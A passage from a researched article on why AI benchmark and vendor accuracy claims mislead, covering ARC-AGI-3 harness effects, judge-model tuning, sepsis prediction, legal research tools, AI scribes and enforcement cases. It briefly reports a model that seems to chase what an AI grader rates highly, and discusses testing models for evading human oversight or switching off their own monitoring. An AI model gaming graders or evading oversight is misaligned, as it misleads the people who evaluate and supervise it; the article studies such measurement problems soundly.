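| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before acting, changed the score by 45 points with the standard harness but only three with the adapter, so the effect of one setting can depend on another. More reasoning didn't always improve the score or increase the cost. The model did better with no reasoning than with a little, and with the standard harness, the run at maximum effort cost about $26,000, while the one at low effort cost about $38,000.

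The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that ARC Prize published both results on the day of the launch. The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement quotes only the 99.9%. In November, the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, also scored higher with the setup adapted for OpenAI's models (100%) than with the standard one (70.3%), according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

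A change of harness can also make progress look faster than it was. ARC Prize's *Results* table lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September in the same column, but only the July score came from the standard harness. With the standard harness in both months, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

Changing the harness may reverse a ranking. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI then ran Sol with retained reasoning and condensed histories and claimed the lead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* later reported 99.95% for Opus 5 with the company's own harness. The reliability of these comparisons depends on how closely the games in each run matched, and Strands Agents was promoting its own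 software.

ARC Prize wants every model to play under the same minimal conditions. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues that commercial developers optimize the harness for each model. Both positions are reasonable, and neither score is fraudulent. ARC Prize now reports both scores. The adapter score is more relevant to a buyer whose own software keeps the model's reasoning between steps, while a buyer whose software discards it may get results closer to the standard score.

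### Attempts, wording and simulated customers

The number of attempts can change a score just as much. Suppose an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, has a 70% chance of completing any task on each attempt. It scores about 70% with one attempt per task, 99.8% if the tester allows five attempts and counts any success, and 17% if all five must succeed. An agent that always completes the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest would score 70% under all three rules.

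Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports tests in which 14 leading models each attempted every task five times. The same agent frequently succeeded in one run and failed in another under identical conditions. The comment warns that a single run can significantly overestimate or underestimate performance. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could also make an agent fail.

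Less conspicuous settings can also affect scores. Zhang and colleagues raised the maximum answer length from 256 to 1,000 tokens because the default cut some models off mid-reasoning. They also gave every model the same prompt, and caution that a vendor's published GSM8k score may be higher than theirs because the vendor can choose the prompt that suits its model best. The gaps between GSM8k and GSM1k scores generally persisted when they tried other prompts.

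Tests of customer service agents often use a language model to play the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues in which replacing the simulated customer changed agents' success rates on retail tasks by up to nine percentage points. The simulated customers made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Caban also cites an audit in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks on an airline booking test, probably because the right outcome was to leave the booking alone. A vendor's score of 50% on such a test would be only 12 percentage points higher than the score for doing nothing.

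### Tuning for the judge

When a benchmark uses a model to score answers, a vendor can train its own model to produce answers that the scoring model rates highly. An experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* comes close to testing this. The researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, but varied how much of the data came from arena conversations. They then used GPT-4o to compare the copies' answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from arena users. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

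| Training data from the arena | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. Some vendors also had far more arena data to train on than others. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the arena data. Of the requests that users sent in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

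Arena replies that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the result is weak evidence about the arena itself. That is a fair reason not to call the gain an arena gain, but it makes the experiment more relevant to benchmarks that rely on a judge model. A bigger problem is that the experiment can't show whether the copies trained on arena data learned a style that GPT-4o rates highly or became better at answering the kind of requests that arena users send. MMLU can't settle this, because a multiple-choice test doesn't measure conversation quality. Human readers would have to compare the answers without knowing which copy wrote them.

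Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra "seems very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly". This is his impression of the model's behavior in use, and it doesn't show that OpenAI trained the model for any particular benchmark.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tunes a summarizer to HHEM, the judge behind Vectara's leaderboard, and then has people check whether the summaries improved. The readers would have to count omissions as well as unsupported claims. If the HHEM rate fell from 5% to 2% but the readers still found unsupported claims in 5% of the summaries, the model would have learned to score better on HHEM, not to avoid unsupported claims. If the readers also found them in only 2%, but found twice as many omissions as before, the model might just be writing less. Vendors might be able to lower their rates with shorter or more heavily copied summaries,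 but without such an experiment, this suspicion rests on how the rate works, and nobody can say by how many points the rates would fall.

### Larger than the gaps between products

In November 2026, the best ARC-AGI-3 scores from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in ARC Prize's table were 100%, 99.1% and 97.7%. The highest and lowest differ by 2.3 points, while the choice of harness changed GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 30 points.

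Score differences between models on the arena are also small compared with the effects of selection. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 17 points apart, and four models scored between them. Even the 11 points that Arena concedes would move a model up two or three places where scores are this close.

Contamination seems to matter less when choosing among the leading models, at least on GSM8k, where their scores dropped little or not at all. But that evidence is from 2024, and a benchmark with fewer public copies or harder questions could give a different result. For a buyer considering a small, cheap model, an eight-point drop could easily be larger than the model's apparent lead over a rival.

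On Vectara's old list, the two best models were 0.1 percentage points apart. If each sentence had a 1% chance of error, cutting summaries from eight sentences to seven would lower the share of summaries with an error by about 0.9 points, nine times that gap.

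## How scores compare with legal requirements and real use

A vendor can earn its score honestly, on questions that its model has never seen, and still not have tested what a law requires or a buyer needs to know. Some researchers look for this problem by comparing benchmark questions with these requirements. Others test products already on the market, using real patients' records or realistic queries, and compare the results with the vendors' claims.

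### Six benchmarks and the EU's list of risks

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act, and an EU code of practice sets out how to meet them. The code lists 13 capabilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and nine harmful tendencies, such as discriminatory bias. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) counted how many benchmark questions test each of these 22 items.

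One study used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by what each one tested. No question was labeled as testing evasion of human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or automated AI research. Only five were labeled as testing autonomy, 17 as testing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 31 as testing cyberattacks. More than 100,000 were labeled as testing a tendency to hallucinate.

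That last number is misleading. Over 80% of those questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, because the labeling treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. This gives "hallucination" a third meaning, besides an unsupported claim in a summary and a wrong answer where the model should have declined. Picking the wrong date for a treaty shows a gap in a model's knowledge, but a clinic can infer little from it about whether the model would add a diagnosis to a patient's letter.

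To check Gemini's labels, Prandi and colleagues had experts label 597 of the questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. These results are good, but they mostly reflect the common labels. A sample of 597 would probably include none of the 17 questions about weapons, so it can't show how reliably Gemini recognizes rare topics. The counts of zero are still believable, because it is hard to imagine a multiple-choice question that tests whether a model hides its actions from its supervisors.

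Gemini also overstated what the questions test. It labeled 9,502 of them as tests of processing images, audio or other kinds of data, and these make up 81% of all capability labels. Most are plain text that only describes something visual, such as a geometry problem. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the real coverage is even thinner than their counts suggest.

A bigger weakness is the choice of benchmarks. The researchers found 23 in the public documents of five large developers, but analyzed only five of those, plus a newer one called Humanity's Last Exam. They left out SecureBio, a biosecurity evaluation that both OpenAI and Anthropic had used, so the figure of 17 questions is weak evidence of how thoroughly those companies tested for biological risks. They also acknowledge that developers commission confidential tests from outside organizations. The study therefore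 supports the narrow conclusion that a vendor can't use high scores on these six benchmarks as evidence that its model won't escape human control, but it doesn't show that nobody tests for this.

Counting questions is also a crude way to measure coverage. The study reports that the benchmarks have 88% coverage of "harmful manipulation", but only because it treats questions about hallucination and bias as covering that risk. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, deal directly with manipulation or deception. Conversely, one realistic exercise that gives a model the chance to switch off its own monitoring could be more informative than thousands of exam questions.

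### Few benchmarks use whole tasks

A benchmark can cover the right subject but use tasks that differ from the buyer's work. Of the 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a user's question into a working database query. About 41% used at least some artificial tasks, such as answering questions about the beliefs of people in a made-up conversation. Only 31% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting.

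Borrowed questions can also have features that nobody intended to test. The review gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition taken without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers, which are harder for language models. This limitation would matter to an accounting firm. About 21% of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, and a model can lose points for a correct answer in the wrong format.

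Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In the rest, a reader can't tell from the reported comparison whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

The review's percentages are approximate. When second reviewers repeated 46 assessments, the average agreement was 0.52 on a scale like Cohen's kappa. For a yes-or-no question, that means two reviewers gave the same answer about 76% of the time. The percentages are probably less reliable for judgments, such as whether a definition is "contested", than for plain facts, such as whether a paper reports a statistical test. All 445 benchmarks come from academic conferences, so the percentages don't describe the private tests that vendors run on their own products.

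### Errors that add up in agent tests

Tests of AI agents can go wrong at more stages. Caban divides the stages into writing the tasks, simulating the customer and judging the result, and proposes multiplying their validities. If the stages preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of what the test should measure, the final score preserves at most 42%.

Multiplying the three factors gives a useful warning but not a way to correct a score. Caban calls the calculation a heuristic, not a theorem, and could not compute the product for any of the five benchmark setups he examined because nobody had measured the third factor in a usable form. The factors are also different kinds of quantity, since one describes how well the tasks represent the intended work and the other two measure agreement. Errors can cancel out if a difficult simulated customer makes an agent look worse and a lenient judge makes it look better.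 Some inputs are also approximate. For example, Caban's task-validity figure for a set of retail tasks comes from the airline tasks in the same benchmark.

The individual measurements he collects are more convincing. Seshadri and colleagues tested how well an agent's results with simulated customers predict its success with real ones. The average error was 11.7% for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company whose customers mostly belong to the second group would have less reason to trust the vendor's success rate.

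Caban also cites a preprint by Gurram that compared automatic judges with two human annotators. The humans agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.84, and a small OpenAI model agreed with them at 0.57. A simple rule that searched for expected words scored 0.05, little better than chance. Caban gives the example of a rule that looks for "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France. The rule will accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time, so repeating the test won't expose the error.

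In Caban's survey of 55 papers on evaluating agents, 26 reported no measure of agreement between judges that corrects for chance. The omission isn't necessarily careless, since several of these papers describe benchmarks that score answers with a fixed rule, such as running a set of software tests. Caban argues that agreement between judges is undefined when there is only one rule, but somebody still has to check that the rule correctly identifies successful answers.

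Caban proposes a minimum agreement of 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha for scores that decide regulatory compliance. That threshold would be hard to meet for hallucination labels, since the expert annotators in FaithBench reached only 0.75, even for the clear categories. A regulator that adopted the threshold would have to define an unsupported claim more precisely before it could accept any hallucination rate.

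### A sepsis warning with two definitions of sepsis

The best-documented comparison between a vendor's figure and independent tests concerns sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that contributes to about a third of US hospital deaths. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses.

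Researchers usually summarize such a model by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Epic's information sheet for the first version of its sepsis prediction model gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported an AUROC of 0.63 for nearly 40,000 hospitalizations at their own medical center. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* adds that the model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and that only 12% of those patients developed sepsis.

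Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said the gap came from different definitions of sepsis and that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and treated it as starting when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use. Epic's model had therefore learned to recognize patients whom doctors were already treating for sepsis, but hospitals want warning of patients whom doctors have missed.

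Epic disputed the findings, arguing in a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses better. That is a fair reply to the complaint about false alarms, although a higher threshold also misses more patients. The choice of threshold doesn't explain the AUROC of 0.63, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

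Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much depends on timing. They kept the model and the hospital the same, used 77,582 hospitalizations, and changed only which of a patient's scores counted:

| Scores that counted | AUROC | Patients with sepsis who were flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
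| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered treatment or a relevant test before the patient met the formal criteria. The model's inputs included such orders, so its score could rise after a doctor suspected sepsis and prescribed antibiotics. An evaluation that counted the later score would credit the model with a prediction the doctor had already made. Using only earlier scores also leaves the model with fewer test results to work from, so part of the drop would probably affect any model. But the last row is the most relevant for a nurse who needs an early warning, and there the model did no better than guessing.

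Results also varied with the patients. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a study of nine hospitals suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful where patients are less ill. The mix of patients can also change within one hospital. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) mentions the changed mix of patients as a possible cause of the excess alerts.

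None of these figures measures whether patients did better with the model than without it. Epic (2021) publicized an independent study that found faster antibiotic treatment and better outcomes with its early warning system. Those findings can be true even if the model sorts patients poorly, because its alerts may prompt a busy team to look again. An accurate model may still achieve nothing if staff ignore it.

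### The second version, and a vendor figure that held up

Epic had begun work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022. Epic changed its definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. It told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). The new version also lets each hospital adjust the model using data from its own past patients.

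This time, the researchers' results were close to the vendor's. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites for the new version of its sepsis model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found 0.82 to 0.92 across four US health systems and 227,091 patient encounters. The new version performed better than the old one at every site. The agreement makes sense because Epic and the researchers now used the same consensus definition of sepsis, and all four health systems had first adjusted the model to their own patients.

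Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees in February 2025 as their source for Epic's figure. A hospital without contacts at Epic would have had trouble finding the figure, let alone checking how the company had produced it.

Even a correct AUROC does not show how many cases a model will miss or how many of its warnings will be false at a given threshold. At Michigan, about 41 in every 1,000 patients in the analysis developed sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60% of them, the model would flag 25 and miss 16. It would also flag about 163 patients without sepsis, so only 13% of its warnings would be correct. At the other three health systems, the share of correct warnings was between 20% and 26%.

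The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more patients than it expected. The model also can't give reliable predictions in the first hour if there is no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period, so the published figures don't count 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases against the model.

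The results may also be biased in the model's favor. The hospitals were already using the new alerts during the study, and the researchers counted a case as sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to do both, making the prediction more likely to be counted as correct. The rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably after the hospitals introduced the new version, which suggests that the effect was small.

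Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* by studying the model while it ran at three Massachusetts hospitals without showing its scores to staff. They got an AUROC of 0.86, in line with Epic's figure, when they used each patient's highest score. The AUROC fell to 0.62 when they checked each hour's score against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from six to 24.

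The first method favors the model because half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm, while half of the patients with sepsis stayed for nearly a week. The method also ignores false alarms that come long before a patient develops sepsis. The second method is closer to what a nurse sees during a shift, but its result depends on the chosen time window. These hospitals also used the general version of the model, without local adjustment. When Wong and colleagues judged the adjusted versions prediction by prediction, over a 12-hour window, the AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85. Local adjustment may account for much of the difference, although the two studies also differ in their patients and methods.

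By August 2025, 95 health care organizations were using the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, but more than 100 still used the first. The confirmed figure doesn't apply to the first version, even though both have the same name.

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Both sides in the sepsis case had taken measurements, but the companies that sold AI legal research tools in 2023 and 2024 made strong claims without publishing evidence. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said that searching for real documents before answering reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

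In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put more than 200 legal questions to three AI legal research tools and to GPT-4, then read the answers themselves. They registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't drop any that gave inconvenient results. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that didn't support the statement. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on about a third of the questions, and the other two tools on about 17%. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, so the vendors were right that searching for documents helps, but they had greatly overstated how much.

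Part of the gap comes from the ambiguity of the word "hallucination". LexisNexis promised that its linked citations would be free of hallucinations, which a reader could take to mean only that every link leads to a real document. In a trial question that the researchers left out of their results, the company's tool described the legal standard for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real case and did set that standard, so a link to it would keep the promise in that sense, but a lawyer who relied on the answer would be citing law that no longer applies.

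This explanation doesn't fit every error. Thomson Reuters had claimed that its answers were "grounded in good law", yet its Westlaw tool attributed a statement to a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. Magesh and colleagues also explain that finding the right document is unusually difficult in law because two rulings can use nearly the same words even though only one applies in the client's state or was still valid on the relevant date. A search based on similar wording can easily return the wrong one.

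Refusals complicate this comparison, as they do on Vectara's leaderboard. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI had similar hallucination rates, but Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. Among the complete answers, roughly one in five from Lexis+ AI contained a hallucination, compared with at least four in ten from Ask Practical Law AI. A buyer who saw only the overall hallucination rates would think the tools equally reliable.

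The study doesn't show how often these tools mislead lawyers in ordinary work. Magesh and colleagues designed the questions to expose weaknesses, so they may be harder than typical queries. With about 200 questions, a rate of 17% has a margin of error of roughly five points either way. The rates describe products from the first half of 2024, and the underlying models have improved greatly since, so the rates can't be used to judge what a law firm would buy now. The method is still current, and it requires only accounts on the products, a fixed list of questions and people who know the law, with no access to the vendors' code or training data.

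They warn against applying their definition to every product. For a tool that summarizes documents, they consider faithfulness to the supplied text more important than factual accuracy. A law firm that uses one product for both research and summaries would need a separate error rate for each use.

### Crash counts without miles

Data from real use often don't solve these problems, even though they come from the actual product and its users. For example, US rules require companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and anyone can count the reports. But Lin and colleagues point out that the counts are not adjusted for exposure, meaning how much each company's cars drove and where.

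Suppose company A reports 20 crashes and company B reports five. If A's cars drove ten million miles and B's drove one million, A had the lower crash rate, at two per million miles compared with B's five. Even the rates could mislead if the companies drove on different kinds of roads, as with California's disengagement reports.

NHTSA warns that the crash reports may be incomplete or unverified, that several may describe the same crash, and that companies differ in how much they know about crashes involving their vehicles. A company whose cars transmit detailed data after every collision, however minor, could report more incidents than a rival that learns of a crash only when a customer complains. Ranking the two by number of reports would penalize the company that monitors its cars more closely.

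A study by Kusano and colleagues, which Lin and colleagues discuss, comes closer to a fair comparison. It compared crashes involving Waymo's cars over 7.14 million miles without a human driver against benchmarks for human drivers. Researchers can calculate a crash rate from the mileage, but the human benchmark must also match the cars' locations, road types and driving conditions. The result applies only to conditions like those in the study, so a good record in a warm, dry city is weak evidence of safety on snow.

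Measuring the rate of rare events takes far more data. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would average only 0.07 in 7.14 million, so a record of no deaths over that distance would be nearly meaningless. A company would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was below the human one. By the same arithmetic, if a hospital's summarizing tool has handled 1,000 letters without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as three in 1,000.

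Waymo could supply the mileage because it operates the cars. Public crash databases don't contain it, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation from public records alone. Lin and colleagues want operators to disclose how they defined crashes and built the human benchmark, and they want independent teams to replicate such results where possible. Similarly, if an office software vendor reports 50 complaints about false summaries, a buyer can't interpret that number without knowing how many summaries the tool produced and how many of them anyone checked against the original.

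## What auditors and enforcers found behind vendors' numbers

Auditors can read a procurement agency's scoring sheets, and enforcement agencies can demand a company's test records. Ordinary buyers can rarely do either. Since 2024, officials in Ontario, Texas and Washington have used these powers to find out what evidence several AI vendors had for their accuracy claims.

### Twenty points out of 530

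An AI scribe listens to a conversation between a doctor and a patient and writes a medical note. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, has approved 20 vendors of this software, and health professionals have been able to buy from its list since April 2025. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how those vendors got onto the list.

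In the first stage, vendors attested that their systems met certain requirements, such as having security controls and generating comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then scored the vendors that had done so:

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias controls | 130 | 89 |
| System security | 93 | 55 |
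| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

A vendor needed 371 of 530 points for approval. No criterion had a minimum, so a product could score zero for the accuracy of its notes and still pass. The average approved vendor would still have had 393 points with a zero for accuracy. Presence in Ontario was worth 159 points, so a vendor that got none of them would have needed a perfect score on everything else.

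The Auditor General recommended giving more weight to accuracy, bias, security and privacy, and setting a minimum score for each. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future AI procurements but rejected the change in weighting, replying that the combined weight of its mandatory and technical criteria was appropriate. The mandatory criteria appear to be the first-stage requirements, which vendors passed by stating that they met them, so they add little evidence of accuracy.

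The minimum accuracy score matters more than the higher weight. Supply Ontario wasn't choosing a single winner, so a higher weight for accuracy would mostly have changed the totals of vendors that passed anyway. With the same pass mark and no minimum, a vendor with zero for accuracy could still pass unless accuracy was worth more than 159 points, or 30% of the total.

### Wrong drugs in simulated appointments

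The accuracy points came from a test in which Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated appointments. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health, two health organizations that Supply Ontario had consulted on the procurement, then judged whether each vendor's notes were accurate and complete. The auditors counted the errors described in the evaluators' comments on the 20 approved vendors, but did not test the software themselves.

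Nine systems made up details that were not in the recordings, such as a referral for therapy, an order for blood tests or a statement that there were "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six of them did so in both. Every approved system made at least one of these errors.

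These are counts of vendors, so 60% is not the share of notes that named the wrong drug. For the mental health details, eleven vendors had one incomplete note and six had two, so 23 of the 40 notes (58%) were incomplete.

Two recordings are far too few to compare vendors. A system that wrote two perfect notes could still, at 95% confidence, make errors in as many as 78% of its notes. But a small sample can refute a claim of near-perfection. If each system fabricated something in only 1% of its notes, the expected number of systems doing so on two recordings would be 0.4, but the evaluators found nine. The recordings may have been harder than an ordinary appointment, which would make the systems look worse than they are in daily use.

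The test's format may also have improved the vendors' results. Vendors processed the recordings offline, sent in the notes and signed an attestation that they had not edited them. The Auditor General warns that a vendor could have run the recordings several times or altered the notes, but does not report that any vendor did. The attestation wouldn't necessarily rule out repeated runs, since a vendor could submit the best of several notes without editing any of them. Supply Ontario agreed with a recommendation to require live demonstrations, but committed only to "consider" them.

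Supply Ontario relied even more heavily on vendors' own statements for security. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors had submitted no outside audit report or security certificate, and five had submitted no assessment of security threats or privacy risks. All of them declared that they had the necessary documents. Vendors had to describe their controls against bias but did not have to submit test results, so Supply Ontario could not tell whether a scribe misunderstood patients with some accents more often than others.

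HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* recounts that Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors occurred while officials were reviewing the scribes, not while doctors were using them. That is correct, and vendors may have fixed some of the problems since. But Supply Ontario approved the vendors whose scribes made these errors, and Crawford cited no later measurement in his reply showing that the products had improved.

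The remaining safeguard is the doctor's review of the notes. OntarioMD's guidelines call for this review, but doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had done it. Supply Ontario will look into whether future contracts can require this confirmation. It would at least record who was responsible for a note, though a doctor in a hurry could confirm without reading. In England, by contrast, the National Health Service tells its organizations to use only scribes registered as medical devices.

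Doctors who use AI scribes argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that the press paid too much attention to the hallucinations. They consider the main finding to be that Supply Ontario relied on vendors' information without independent verification. The scoring table partly supports them. Security, which vendors largely vouched for themselves, was worth 93 points. Accuracy, the only quality that outside experts checked with a common test, was worth 20.

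### A test sample that the vendor called too small

The same audit covers the Document Verification Service, which is meant to let people in Ontario prove their identity online before using government services. Users take a live video of themselves and smile or move their face when asked, and the software checks that they are real people and matches their faces. Ontario's rules on government AI require ministries to choose systems that the vendor has trained and tested on representative data.

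The ministry in charge had two vendor test reports, from November 2022 and February 2023. The first covered 214 people, a group the report itself described as "too small" and not diverse enough to represent the Canadian population. The second covered a test of the defenses against fake faces on people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70, so it contained no evidence about anyone in their forties or over 70.

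When a tester divides a sample of 214 people into groups, some groups can be very small. If 11 of the people belonged to one ethnic minority and the software recognized all of them, its failure rate for that minority could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. People the software rejected would face delays in getting services.

The vendor told the ministry in writing about the weakness of its own test. The ministry did not challenge the reports and, at the time of the audit, had no plan for more representative testing. Rules that require vendors to disclose the limits of their tests, like Article 13 of the AI Act, would not have helped, because the ministry already had the disclosure. The ministry has since said that its phased introduction of the service includes testing with diverse users and that people can verify their identity in person instead. The Auditor General of Ontario has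 not yet checked these claims.

### "Less than 1 per 100,000"

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries and that at least four major Texas hospitals used it. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000.

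These are the same number, since 0.001% is one in 100,000, but a hospital could easily take them for two separate results. If every critical error also counts as severe, the second figure implies the first.

The rate that Pieces advertised covers only severe errors, unlike Vectara's. Suppose 5% of a product's summaries contain something unsupported, and reviewers class one in 5,000 of those as severe. The severe rate is then 0.001%, and the vendor could truthfully advertise either figure. The rate's meaning also depends on whether Pieces counted errors per sentence or per summary.

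At the advertised rate, 5.4 million summaries would contain at most about 54 severe hallucinations. Supporting that claim would require checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors.

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces in September 2024. He said in the press release that an investigation had found that Pieces "made deceptive claims" about the accuracy of its products and put the public interest at risk. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal, a health privacy news site, that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing", that it believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and that the press release misrepresented the agreement.

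The announcement gave no corrected rate, so an outsider can't settle this dispute. The true rate might have been one in 50,000, one in 500, or the one Pieces advertised.

Under the settlement, Pieces must explain any metric it advertises, including how it defines the metric and calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor to substantiate its claims. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) notes that Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces did not have to pay one. The agreement lasts five years, though the company says the attorney general can cancel it on request after one year.

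The duty to explain addresses the right problem, because a hospital that knows what "severe" covers, how many summaries Pieces checked and who checked them can judge whether the evidence supports the rate. But the auditor is optional, so Pieces can comply by accurately describing a weak test. A hospital without a statistician may be no better off with that description than with the bare percentage.

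### A real score on the wrong kind of text

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. It can challenge an accuracy claim without establishing how accurate the product is, because a company also breaks the law by making a claim without adequate evidence. The FTC's cases are therefore more informative about vendors' evidence than about their products.

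Workado sold a tool to detect AI-written text, mainly to marketers, students and other writers. It advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. The complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* alleges that Workado took a free model from the internet and did not test it. Students in Norway had developed the model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it only on summaries of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

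The 98.3% was a real score from the students' own tests. They had also tested the model on other kinds of text and published those results:

| What the students measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on academic text | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text | 74.5% |
| Share of AI-written non-academic text that the model caught | 53.2% |

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it compared the advertised 98%, which is accuracy, with 53%, which is sensitivity. The like-for-like comparison is 98.3% with 74.5%, which is still a damaging gap for a company whose customers mostly submitted marketing copy.

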